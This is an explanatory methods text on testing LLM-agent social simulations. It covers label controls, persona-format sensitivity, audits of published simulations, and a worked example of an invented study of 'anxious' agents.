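A single psychological word in a model's prompt may produce the result, even if the model doesn't recognise the experiment. Label controls, which turn McDermott's renaming test into an experiment, can show whether the word has this effect.

### Six changes to one prompt

Suppose Nora, the anxious accountant, rechecks 60 per cent of invoices before paying them, while her colleagues recheck 30 per cent. The table lists six label controls, roughly in order of increasing effort.

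| Control | Nora's new prompt | If she still rechecks 60% | If she drops to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "You are an accountant." | The word wasn't needed. | The result depended on the word. |
| Reverse it | "You are a calm accountant." | Any mention of mood may have this effect. | The direction of the word matters. |
| Use a neutral token | "You are a florp accountant." | Any unusual label may have this effect. | The token lacks something that "anxious" supplies. |
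| Use a wrong word | "You are a nostalgic accountant." | The effect isn't specific to anxiety. | "Anxious" does something that "nostalgic" doesn't. |
| Describe the state | "You often expect bad news and find it hard to relax." | The meaning is enough without the word. | The effect may depend on the word itself. |
| Paraphrase and reformat | "Nora: accountant, anxious", as a list | The result survives this rewording. | The result belongs to one version of the prompt. |

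None of these outcomes would show that Nora is anxious. The controls show what a result depends on, but evidence of a construct such as anxiety has to come from outcomes that can't be predicted from the words.

Deleting a word also shortens the prompt, so a researcher may want to put something neutral in its place. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial agents, includes such a placebo. During the simulation, the researchers repeated the agent's persona in one condition and a notice that the simulation was for research purposes in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents behaved much the same with the notice as with no reminder, while the persona reminders changed their behaviour far more. The test had only five runs per condition, and the notice isn't entirely neutral, because it tells the model it's in a simulation.

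The reminders also had opposite effects on different personas. They appeared to have no effect when the results were averaged over all three personas (p = 0.89), so researchers should test each label separately before pooling the results.

Added text can interfere with the effect under study. When Ren and colleagues added an unrelated preference, such as liking muted colours, the effect of the trait they were studying fell by up to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B.

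Replacing a trait's name with an undefined token like "florp" shows the effect of the rest of the sentence. Defining the token with examples tests whether the familiar name has any effect beyond its meaning. Ren and colleagues found that an invented trait name, defined in this way, had about the same effect as the ordinary one. Renaming a trait therefore offers little protection against a stereotype if the prompt explains the new name.

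A wrong label should resemble the original in tone and strength. Replacing "anxious" with "furious" would be a harder test than replacing it with "nostalgic", because "furious" is also unpleasant and intense. Bose's benchmark had no such condition.

Researchers can run a similar control inside a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) calculates directions in a model's activations from examples that do and don't show a trait. Directions calculated after shuffling the examples' labels didn't produce the trait, and neither did random directions. The effect therefore depended on the correct labels, although, as with the emotion features, a direction for a different label would be a stricter comparison.

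A description should cover the state without mentioning the outcome being measured. "You double-check everything" would be a request for the extra checks. As with a persona, people who don't know the study can read the description and report what behaviour it suggests.

Paraphrasing takes the most compute because it multiplies the number of runs. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues combined three sentence frames with three lists of adjectives for each trait. This gave nine versions of the agreeable persona, but all nine contained the word "agreeable", so comparing them can't show whether the effect depends on that word.

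### Confirmation bias in a fake-news simulation

Besides its audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* reran five published simulations. The clearest example of a label control is its version of a fake-news study by Yuhan Liu and colleagues. Thirty agents with different ages and personalities discuss a false story that two of them have heard at the start. In each of 20 rounds, an agent talks to three others, updates its memory and says whether it believes the story.

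The original prompt included a statement that people often show confirmation bias (a preference for information that fits what they already believe) and an instruction for the agents to "demonstrate a similar tendency". The auditors ran the simulation with this instruction, without it, and with a reversed instruction to favour information that contradicted the agents' beliefs. They used GPT-3.5 and ran each version 18 times, three times for each of six stories.

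At the end, an average of 56.11 per cent of the agents believed the story when given the instruction, compared with 32.78 per cent without it. The difference is 23.33 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1).

The interval is the best guide because the reported t and P values don't match. A t value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom implies a P value of about 0.0004, but the auditors give 0.011. If the printed spreads are standard deviations, 0.011 fits a test that treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. That test would give a wider interval, about 6 to 41 points. The instruction increased belief under either calculation, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

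About ten of the 30 agents still believed the story without the instruction, but this doesn't show that they had a natural confirmation bias. Two of them may be the agents who had the story from the start. The others may have found it plausible or gone along with their peers, or GPT-3.5 may tend to make characters agree. The rest of the prompt, which still told agents that they were simulating a real person, could also have contributed.

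The average also hides differences between stories. In nearly all the runs with scientific misinformation, such as a claim about hurricanes at the equator, every agent rejected the story within five rounds, so belief in some of the other stories must have been well above a third.

The share of believers is a poor measure of confirmation bias. An agent with this bias should distrust information that contradicts its beliefs, so agents who began as sceptics should have resisted the story more strongly. Instead, the instruction made belief more common. The auditors report that agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then endorsed the story. Perhaps the word "bias" prompted GPT-3.5 to play gullible people. A more direct test would give agents equally good evidence for and against their current view and record which they accept.

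The reversed prompt is also hard to interpret. The auditors describe it at one point as an instruction to avoid confirmation bias and stay objective, but they told the agent to prefer whatever contradicts it, which is no more objective than preferring whatever agrees with it. An unbiased comparison needs a separate prompt, such as "judge each claim by the evidence".

The deleted passage contained both the name of the bias and a description of it, so this experiment can't separate them. Four versions could:

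| | No description | Description |
|---|---|---|
| **No name** | The auditors' deleted version | "You are more inclined to believe information that fits your beliefs." |
| **Name** | "You show confirmation bias." | The original version |

If the name alone increased belief as much as the full passage, the result would depend mainly on what GPT-3.5 associates with the name. The researcher could then replace it with a wrong name, such as "hindsight bias", the tendency to feel that one knew the outcome all along. If belief rose just as much, any mention of bias might be enough to increase it.

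To check whether the wording of the rest of the prompt mattered, the auditors reworded it by about as much as deleting the instruction had changed the prompt. Agents with the instruction still believed the story more often than agents without it, by 16.1 points (95 per cent interval 8.2 to 24.1). In these runs, agents without the instruction behaved more like those with the reversed instruction than like those with the original.

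The original simulation therefore can't show that agents develop confirmation bias on their own. Researchers could still use it to study how a story spreads among agents designed to have that bias, provided they disclose the design in their report.

### The other four reproductions

The auditors changed more in most of their other reproductions, and only the message chain has a simple label control.

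| Simulation | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social balance | Agents had personalities and inferred friendships from conversation. | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. |
| Message chain | The auditors deleted "as accurately as possible". | Messages lost their original meaning faster. |
| Herding | Agents talked to their peers instead of reading a list of answers. | Agents switched to their peers' answer less often. |
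| Network growth | Agents chose friends by impression instead of by number of friends. | The pattern survived. |

In social balance theory, a group of three is balanced if all are friends, if all are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. The auditors gave the agents personalities, let them describe their opinions in their own words, and replaced the stated friendships with conversations. A program then classified each description as positive or negative.

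The auditors introduced these changes step by step to separate their effects. Interaction alone made almost no difference. Adding personalities reduced the share of balanced groups by 14 points, and hiding the relationships, which the auditors call Unawareness, reduced it by 26. Since the total fall was also 26 points, the second figure probably includes the first. If so, hiding the relationships accounts for only about 12 points of the fall, and adding personalities accounts for 14.

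The auditors attribute the higher balance in the original version to models that recognised the theory and acted it out. Some agents named the theory in their reasoning, which supports this explanation. But hiding the relationships also deprived the agents of information. An agent can't side with its friend against an enemy if it doesn't know the two are enemies. A label control would give agents the same facts in less recognisable words, for example by saying that Ana avoids Ben at lunch.

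In the message chain, each of 15 agents passed a text on to the next in its own words. The original prompt, from a study by Xuan Liu and colleagues, told agents to be as accurate as possible. The auditors compared it with a version without this phrase and one that told agents to be inaccurate, with 100 chains per version. Without the phrase, the messages drifted away from the original text faster (estimate 0.011, p < 0.0001).

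The reported difference between the deleted and reversed versions is not statistically significant (estimate 0.044, p = 0.079), but this isn't evidence that the two are equal. The estimate is four times as large as the significant one, and its 95 per cent interval, from about −0.005 to 0.093, includes both no difference and a much larger one. To show that two versions are practically equal, a researcher has to set in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The two estimates may also be on different scales, because their intervals differ almost tenfold in width even though each comparison used the same number of chains.

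To study herding, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed a model a list of its peers' answers to multiple-choice questions. The auditors instead had the peers argue for an answer in conversation, and GPT-4o mini switched to that answer less often. They report an odds ratio of 1.54 between the two designs, so if the model switched 30 per cent of the time in conversation, it would switch about 40 per cent of the time with the list. However, the regression formula in their methods section has no term for the design, so it is unclear how they obtained the ratio.

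The auditors call the original herding a probable artefact, but their redesign also made the majority harder to see. Even an agent that really responds to its peers should follow them less when it has to work out what they think.

Network growth gave the opposite result. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) had new agents join a network and choose friends from a list of names and friend counts, and a few agents ended up with a large share of the connections. The auditors removed the counts and had each newcomer talk to every member before choosing. The unequal pattern remained, so it didn't require visible friend counts. The number that describes its shape rose only from 1.90 to 2.13, but the interval for this difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, which is too wide to show that the two networks had the same shape.

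In these five cases, most effects became weaker and one survived. According to the audit's abstract, however, reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under its principles. The auditors chose simulations that broke at least one of two principles, had published code and compared agents with people, so we can't estimate from these results how often findings in the field would disappear.

### One persona in three formats

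Label controls change the wording as well as the label, so a researcher needs to know how much the result varies when only the wording or layout changes. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

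Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, both with the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. The team wrote this persona as prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 62.0 to 88.3).

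| Model | Change from prose to list | Change from prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a gap between formats of 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 point for DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek, or only prose and tables in GPT-5.2, might have concluded that format hardly matters.

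The versions differ slightly in meaning. The prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list has a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", which sounds more forceful. But this extra emphasis can't be the whole explanation, because the table contains the same instruction and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 97 per cent of the time with the table. The program also counted any answer it couldn't read after one retry as defection, so it would help to know how often this happened with each format.

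The effect of a format also depended on the opponent. When Ye and colleagues had the same agents play four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points and the table changed it by 59. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the effect of the list grew to 75 points and that of the table shrank to 1. This is probably because agents react to each other's moves, so one defection can lead to many, while two agents that both start by cooperating may never reveal how readily they would defect. A paraphrase can therefore matter for a single agent or for a group without mattering for both.

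### Format and settings in a social network

The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on regulating AI. Over 15 rounds, the agents posted, replied and shared each other's posts. The team measured how far they kept to their own side:

assortativity = (same-side share − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

If 60 per cent of interactions are between agents on the same side and chance would produce 40 per cent, assortativity is 0.33. Writing the personas as prose instead of a list lowered assortativity by 0.194 in GPT-5.2. The standard version in the team's earlier paper scored 0.247, so a change of format could remove most of what looked like an echo chamber. Assortativity fell by only 0.035 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not clearly change in the other two models.

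GPT-5.2 agents given the list and those given the prose chose the same kind of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but interacted with the same agent only 55.1 per cent of the time. The second figure overstates the effect of format because it counts cases where neither agent interacted with anyone as disagreements. Two runs of an identical prompt would also differ somewhat. The wording changed too, because the list gave each agent's view as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose put it into words.

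Other changes to the simulation alter the agents' situation, unlike rewriting a list as prose, which corresponds to no change in the social world. In the earlier paper, placing agents among more like-minded neighbours raised assortativity from 0.142 to 0.287. One would expect such an effect from a real change in the agents' situation, and it helps to show when the result holds.

The two papers also show why one non-significant test can't establish that a setting is harmless. In the earlier paper, making GPT-5.2 agents active more often had no significant effect on the network, but showing them more posts did. In the later paper, activity had a significant effect and the number of posts shown did not. The later paper used a different statistical test, which may explain part of the disagreement.

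### Comparing the label with the wording

Ye and colleagues also renamed the moves in the prisoner's dilemma. In a moral version of the instructions, players could "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" the other person, with the same payoffs as before. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 19.3 points higher than with the standard instructions, which looks like a clear effect of moral language.

However, cooperation can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have been at most 80.7 per cent with the standard instructions. The same prose persona had produced 98.2 per cent cooperation in the experiment on formats, at least 17.5 points more. According to its appendix, the team described the game differently in each experiment, which may explain the gap. If so, the moral language had about as much effect as an incidental difference between two ordinary descriptions. The moral version also left out the name "Prisoner's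 Dilemma", so the names of the moves weren't the only change.

To separate a label from its wording, a researcher can write the whole prompt in several ways and run each version with and without the label. Each wording then counts as one observation:

label effect = average of (result with the label − result without it)

standard error = standard deviation of these differences ÷ √(number of wordings)

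Suppose she writes Nora's prompt in five ways, and the word "anxious" changes the share of invoices Nora rechecks by 30, 22, 18, 5 and −5 points. The average is 14 points, the standard deviation is 13.9 and the standard error is 6.2. With five wordings, the 95 per cent interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or about −3 to 31 points. The interval includes zero, so the word may have no general effect.

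If she had used only the first wording, she would have found an effect of 30 points. A thousand more runs with that wording would have made the figure more precise, but wouldn't have shown that another wording reverses the effect. If the five differences had been 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12 points, the average would still be 14, but the interval would run from about 12 to 16. She could then say with some confidence that the word matters across wordings like these.

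The auditors' fake-news result is fairly good by this standard. The instruction increased belief by 23.3 points with the original wording and by 16.1 points after rewording, but two estimates are too few to show how much the effect varies.

The researcher should choose the wordings before she sees any results and have other people confirm that they mean the same thing. The wordings should differ as much as other researchers' prompts would and include at least one list or table, because five lightly edited sentences might not reveal a change as large as the one in GPT-5.2. She should also repeat the comparison for each model, because the spread between wordings in DeepSeek is a poor guide to the spread in GPT-5.2.

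## Showing that a group outcome was not written into the individual rules

Many studies make claims about a group of agents, for example that it split into camps or settled on a convention because of how the agents interacted. To support such a claim, a researcher has to show that the group outcome wasn't already written into the rules she gave to individuals. She can still give them rules, as agent-based modellers always have.

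### Schelling's households

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which households from two groups move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Suppose each household wants at least three of its eight neighbours to be from its own group. A household with exactly three is content, even though its other five neighbours are from the other group. But if one of the three leaves, the household leaves too, which may push another household below three. Such moves can turn a mixed neighbourhood into a segregated one, even though no household wanted segregation.

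Schelling built in the preference that makes households with too few similar neighbours move away, so it would be circular to report that they do. His result was the group pattern, which shows that a mild preference can be enough to segregate a neighbourhood. Modellers call this generative sufficiency, meaning that the rules are enough to produce the pattern in that simulated world.

Schelling's model doesn't show that people follow its rule, because other rules could produce the same pattern. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026; not the Zhao and colleagues who analysed agents' logs) quote a comparison by the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social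 simulation*, object that Schelling's model makes segregation look like the natural result of mutual dislike and leaves out causes such as structural racism and redlining, the denial of mortgages in minority districts. "Dislike" overstates what the rule requires, but the model does leave out these causes.

### Emergent and imposed results

The ODD protocol (overview, design concepts and details), published by Volker Grimm and colleagues in 2006, is a common format for describing agent-based models. Under its "emergence" heading, modellers state which results arise from what individuals do and which ones the rules impose more or less directly. In Schelling's model, the rules make a household leave when it has too few similar neighbours, and the segregated pattern emerges from these moves.

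One curve can contain both sorts of result. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, use the example of the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. In its agent-based version, each agent follows one rule at every step:

adopt if x₁ < p, or if x₂ < q × share of neighbours who have adopted

Here x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of neighbours. With a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.15, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of adopting when no neighbour has done so and about an 8 per cent chance when half of them have. Adopters never give the product up, so the rules guarantee that the adoption curve never falls. Its S shape, slow at first and then steeper, depends on neighbours influencing each other, and it disappears when a modeller sets q to zero.

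### When the rule is a sentence

A language model has no parameter q that the modeller can set to zero. It interprets a written instruction, which may convey more than the modeller intended. The instruction "You prefer your own kind, like most people in this divided city" states the group outcome. A more careful instruction can still cue what the model learned in training about Schelling, whose work is in many textbooks, or about the history of American cities.

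Zeng and colleagues imagine rebuilding the Bass model with 100 language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. The two can talk only once per simulated year, so the modeller keeps them on topic by telling them to discuss the product and reach a decision. She might also add that anyone who has seen six advertisements must buy it, but then their conversations hardly affect the result. Each intervention moves the simulation from "modelling decisions" towards "staging decisions". If the final curve is too steep, she has no single parameter to adjust, and rewriting a prompt may change several things at once.

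This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often these problems spoil a real study. It also leaves out a possible solution, which is to treat one added sentence as the parameter and measure its effect.

### How RePair tests a rule

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, do this with a method called RePair. They start with a simulated world that doesn't contain the rule and check that the outcome could rise or fall. In their segregation world, 32 white and Black households live on a block in mid-century America for 20 half-year periods. When households could choose any number of actions, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and a household decided to move in only one of six test runs. When each had to choose a single action, moves occurred in all six. The team also found from the logs that the program had ignored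 some decisions to move. They fixed this and froze the settings before testing any rule.

Next, the researchers write each rule as one sentence, along with several rewordings that keep its meaning, and register a prediction about the group outcome. As in a label control, they then run the same world with and without the sentence, keeping everything else fixed. They measure how far the outcome moves in the predicted direction and average this effect over many combinations of model and wordings. Finally, they read the logs to see whether the agents did what the proposed explanation requires.

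The team tested 23 rules in four worlds. For 12 of them, the 90 per cent interval lay wholly in the predicted direction.

| World | Group outcome | Rules tested | Rules with a clear effect as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation | How much more often white households leave than Black ones | 8 | 5 |
| Public goods | How often players contribute | 5 | 3 |
| Group discussion | How far opinions move towards an extreme | 5 | 1 |
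| Changing partners | How much players contribute | 5 | 3 |

If none of the rules had any effect, only about one of the 23 would be expected to pass by chance. The sentences clearly changed what the groups did, but this doesn't show that the changes arose from interaction between agents.

### Rules that contain the result

The largest effect came from the sentence "You take the option that leaves you the most credits." Players in this public goods game contributed in 84.8 per cent of their decisions without the sentence, and adding it lowered that figure by 78.6 percentage points. Players received 20 credits per period and lost 0.6 credits on each one they contributed, so the sentence is close to an instruction not to contribute, and the result was, in ODD's terms, imposed by the rule.

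The team tested how many configurations of the public-goods world they needed to reach the same conclusions as they did with all 268 (67 for each of four models). Samples of four identified the strongest rule 99.9 per cent of the time, but this was the money-maximising rule, which any reader could have predicted. Samples of 20 reached the same verdict on all five rules only 52 per cent of the time, and samples of 40 did so 80 per cent of the time.

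The hardest rule to predict was inequity aversion, which the team expected to increase cooperation. Its main wording was "You do not like ending a period with less than the others got." On average, the rule changed how often players contributed by only 0.4 points, and half of its 26 wordings made players contribute less often. The main wording is consistent with either effect, because a player can avoid ending up with less by punishing those who keep their credits, which might make them contribute, or by keeping her own.

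Chance may explain part of this split. Each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 configurations, and if the true effect were zero, we would expect about half of the estimates to fall on each side of zero. But the effect also varied more between wordings for this rule than for any other. Moving the sentence from the end of the profile to near the beginning also shifted its effect by 10.9 points towards less cooperation.

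In the segregation world, the most consistent effect came from a one-sentence rule saying that the family would rather not live where most of the neighbours "are not your own kind". With this rule, 11.2 per cent of White households and 5.2 per cent of Black households left each period, compared with 5.8 and 3.4 per cent without it. The difference between the groups grew from 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points, as Liu and colleagues had predicted.

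The sentence's literal meaning doesn't explain this well. Black households made up 30 per cent of the block at the start, so they had more reason to leave than white households. The program replaced departing households with equal numbers from each group, which may have put white households in the minority later. But white households also left more often without the rule. The models may have recognised the setting and reproduced the history of white flight. Running the same block with two invented group names would show how much of the difference depends on that history.

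### Effects that come too early

The logs were most useful in the world with changing partners, which the team based on research into whether cooperation spreads from person to person. Sixteen players sat at four tables and changed tables after each of five periods, so that no two met twice. Between periods, players saw on a screen what the people at their last table had contributed. One rule, "You tend to do what the people around you were doing," raised contributions, as one would expect if generosity were spreading.

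However, most of the increase was already there in the first period, before anyone had seen the screen:

| Rule | Average effect over all periods | Effect in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Do what others were doing | +1.76 credits | +1.6 credits |
| Treat contributions as what people normally do | +0.92 credits | +0.7 credits |
| One person easing off makes little difference | −1.80 credits | −1.2 credits |

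Players can't copy contributions they haven't seen, so copying can't explain the first-period effects. Perhaps the first sentence describes a sociable person, and the models played that person as generous. A study that reported only the overall average would have looked like good evidence of a cascade.

Some cooperation or slacking may still have spread later. The effect of the third rule grew from 1.2 credits in the first period to an average of about 2 in the other four. The players could have been reacting to the screen or contributing less over time anyway. The team notes that a further experiment would have to change what players learn about each other.

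In the discussion world, four agents with different opinions talked until they agreed. When told that they would rather say what they thought than end up in the middle, they took 6.2 speaking turns per run instead of 2.5, but their opinions did not become clearly more extreme. This result counts against the theory that frank discussion polarises these agents. It also shows that a rule can change individual behaviour without producing the expected group outcome.

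The reverse happened with a segregation rule about getting to know new neighbours and thinking better of them. It reduced the share of actions directed at neighbours from 43 to 34 per cent, so the simulation never properly tested the effect of contact.

### Removing the interaction

A more direct test is to stop the agents from influencing each other, much like setting q to zero in the Bass model. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) proposes one version but does not try it. A researcher keeps the simulation's structure but replaces the language-model agents with simple ones that ignore each other and choose at random, making each choice as often as the original agents did. If the group pattern is practically the same, the conversations probably didn't produce it.

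The result of this test depends on which choice frequencies the researcher gives the random agents. In the naming game, Llama agents' first choices were almost evenly split between Q and M, yet groups ended up agreeing. Random agents using the first-round frequencies would almost never all choose the same letter, which suggests that interaction produced the agreement. But if the researcher used frequencies from the end of a run in which every agent chose M, the random agents would all choose M too, and she would wrongly conclude that interaction had no effect.

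The test also can't explain an average, such as the number of credits contributed, because copying the frequencies also copies the average. To explain an average, she could keep the language-model agents and leave the screen between periods blank. If the copying rule raised contributions just as much, she wouldn't need a cascade to explain the increase.

### A safeguard that got credit for the menu

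Matched runs are informative only if nothing else differs between them. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) found that their own simulation of hotel bookings did not meet this condition. Language models played the buyers and sellers, and the platform had two safeguards. One blocked messages about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stopped sellers from forcing extras, such as breakfast, into the basic price.

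They measured welfare, the total gain to both sides:

welfare = value to the buyer − cost to the seller − value of the buyer's best alternative

The price doesn't appear because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. In the first version, the safeguards seemed to raise welfare a great deal, but they had come with a different way of making offers. Unprotected buyers had to take or leave a single package. Protected buyers saw a basic offer with optional extras, and a program chose the best combination for them. Zhu and Chang then gave everyone the same offer format and the same program:

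| Model | Apparent gain from the safeguards | Gain with the same format for everyone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +87.4 | +7.2 (−8.1 to 23.8) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +35.0 | −13.9 (−26.2 to −5.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +28.8 | +23.8 (−1.5 to 56.6) |

For the two smaller models, the format produced most or all of the gain credited to the safeguards. This doesn't show that the safeguards fail, because each buyer had only one conversation per condition and results from single conversations were unstable. The four buyers with the largest gains in the 14B model first gained 229 on average, but only 37.6 when Zhu and Chang repeated their conversations three times.

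It is also unclear whether the sellers were seeking profit, as their prompt instructed. In a small test with three buyers, sellers under stronger pressure to make money earned 33.8 on average, while the standard "self-interested" sellers earned 57.5. Zhu and Chang therefore tried sellers that followed coded rules. When the seller maximised its profit, the safeguards lowered welfare by 24.5. When the seller forced in extras that cost more than they were worth to the buyer, the safeguards raised welfare by 18.7. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases. The safeguards' effect on welfare therefore depended on whether the researchers had written the harm that the safeguards prevent into the seller's rules.

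### Believable groups and plausible mechanisms

Many studies don't compare rules. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour with interacting language-model agents and found that 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 relied on it alone. Subjective assessment here includes asking people or language models whether the behaviour is believable, as in *Generative Agents*, and noting that it resembles a familiar social pattern. Zhao and colleagues cite the 22 as studies that relied on believability, which is narrower than what the review counted.

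Neither sort of assessment can detect a built-in result. Agents instructed to quarrel may quarrel very believably, and we would also expect results to resemble a well-known pattern if the model was trained on text about it. About half of the studies in the review did make some objective comparison with outside evidence. A single person coded the studies. The review covers papers found by March 2025, so practice may have changed since.

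Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this partly to cost, but their own estimates suggest that a few repeats were affordable. At June 2025 prices, they estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a cheap model cost about $5, so 20 repetitions would have cost about $100. Searching thoroughly through many settings was still expensive, especially with a better model.

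Zhao and colleagues want researchers to judge whether the mechanism in a simulation is a plausible account of the real one, as well as whether the simulation produces the pattern. Their scale has four levels, which they illustrate with a simulated social network:

| Level | What the study has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply freely. |
| 1 | A defined pattern that the simulation produces | Opinions split into two clusters. |
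| 2 | A hypothesis that links parts of the simulation to real causes | The feed promotes popular posts, which drives the split. |
| 3 | Evidence that bears on the hypothesis | The split shrinks when the feed promotes them less. |

A prompt that forces the pattern is acceptable at Level 1, where the only claim is that the agents can produce it. To claim an explanation, the researcher has to say whether the prompt represents something in the world. "You distrust people who disagree with you" might represent an attitude found in a survey, or the researcher might have added it only to produce two clusters.

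The scale is more useful for finding missing parts of an argument than for judging the parts that are there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that adding some evidence is easy. The changing-partners study has a defined pattern, a hypothesis and evidence, but the evidence from the first period counts against the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues also warn against using evidence about single agents to support a claim about the group. For example, showing that each agent remembers its conversations doesn't explain why the group split.

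### The case for exploring

A simulation can be useful without a plausible mechanism. Zhao and colleagues describe a project in which a university's emergency planners spent a year helping design simulations with language-model agents. The planners distrusted the predictions, but mistakes in the simulations reminded them of things they knew and hadn't mentioned, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation. Larooij and Törnberg, who doubt that most current simulations can support findings about society, also think they can help in the early stages of developing a theory.

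Taillandier and colleagues set stricter conditions, accepting exploratory simulations only if the pattern persists across repeated runs, rewordings and different models, and if evidence could prove the resulting hypothesis wrong. These conditions are too strict for the emergency planners, since one strange run can be enough to remind someone of a ramp. They are reasonable for a researcher who proposes a mechanism, because a hypothesis that depends on one wording of inequity aversion may fail when the wording changes.

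Calling a model "exploratory" can also become an excuse. Zhao and colleagues cite Eckhart Arnold's criticism of research that simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma for over thirty years with almost no successful applications to real cases. Arnold argues that when critics pointed this out, modellers retreated to the claim that their models were only exploratory. Researchers can avoid this by stating the purpose before they see the results and naming the next test. Liu and colleagues present RePair as a way to screen explanations before testing them on people. After the changing-partners result, for example, a researcher could run the game with a blank screen hiding the contributions, and recruit human players only if this changes what the agents do.

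## Judging and reporting a complete study

"Anxiety Makes AI Agents Cautious" is an invented paper, used here as an example because one small study can contain most of the problems a reviewer has to look for.

### An invented study of anxious agents

Each agent looks after some savings. A module in its scaffold stores a number from 0 to 10 called "anxiety", which code raises after a loss and lowers as time passes. In each run, a fresh copy of the model reads a record of recent gains and losses, followed by a line such as "anxiety: 7". It then chooses between a guaranteed $50 and a coin toss for $110 or nothing. The scaffold doesn't compute this choice, which is the study's outcome.

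The team runs each condition 200 times. Agents without the module choose the coin toss, the risky option, 50 per cent of the time. Agents with it choose the coin toss 30 per cent of the time. The team concludes that anxiety makes AI agents cautious.

A reviewer asks for three label controls. In the first, the team shows the module's number under the meaningless name "G1073". In the second, it removes the module and leaves only the word "anxiety" in the prompt. In the third, it restores the module but labels the number "calm", even though the number still rises after losses.

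| Condition | Line in the prompt | Risky choices | Difference from no module (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | None | 50% | |
| Full module | "anxiety: 7" | 30% | −20 points (−29 to −11) |
| Module with a neutral name | "G1073: 7" | 48% | −2 points (−12 to 8) |
| Word without the module | "anxiety" | 31% | −19 points (−28 to −10) |
| Module labelled "calm" | "calm: 7" | 58% | +8 points (−2 to 18) |

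The intervals come from the standard approximation for a difference between two proportions:

interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ 200 + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ 200)

For the full module, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.3. The square root is 0.048, so the interval extends 9.4 points either way.

The first four conditions form a two-by-two experiment, with and without the word and with and without the module. The team can therefore estimate how much each one reduces risky choices:

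effect of the word = average of (50 − 31) and (48 − 30) = 18.5 points

effect of the module = average of (50 − 48) and (31 − 30) = 1.5 points

The 95 per cent intervals are 12 to 25 points for the word and −5 to 8 for the module, so the word accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The "calm" condition supports this, because the rate of risky choices was 28 points higher (19 to 37) when the same module was called "calm" than when it was called "anxiety". The evidence that "calm" makes agents bolder than no label is weaker, since that interval includes zero.

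The team could reply that "G1073" is an unfair test because the model has no information about what the number measures. A fairer version would define the number without mentioning emotion, such as "G1073 rises after losses and fades with time".

The averages could also hide an effect of the number itself. Suppose half the agents saw "anxiety: 2" and gambled 45 per cent of the time, while the other half saw "anxiety: 9" and gambled 15 per cent of the time. The average would still be 30 per cent. The team can look for this pattern in its existing runs, but agents with high numbers have also had more losses. The team would have to assign the numbers at random to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the losses.

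### What the team can conclude

The team can claim at most that, with this model, prompt and gamble, including the word "anxiety" reduced risky choices by 18.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 12 to 25), averaged over agents with and without the module. It should add that it found no clear effect of the module on the average rate of risky choices, but can't rule out a reduction of up to 8 points.

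The interval reflects only chance differences between runs of one model with a few fixed prompts. Lin points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a thousand participants, because they all come from the same trained network.

Several other sentences would go too far, although some of them may be true:

| Sentence | Why the data don't support it |
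|---|---|
| "Anxiety makes AI agents cautious." | The team changed a word and measured one gamble in one model. It didn't show that any agent was anxious or generally cautious. |
| "The anxiety module makes agents cautious." | Under a neutral name, the module changed the rate by only 2 points, and the interval includes zero. |
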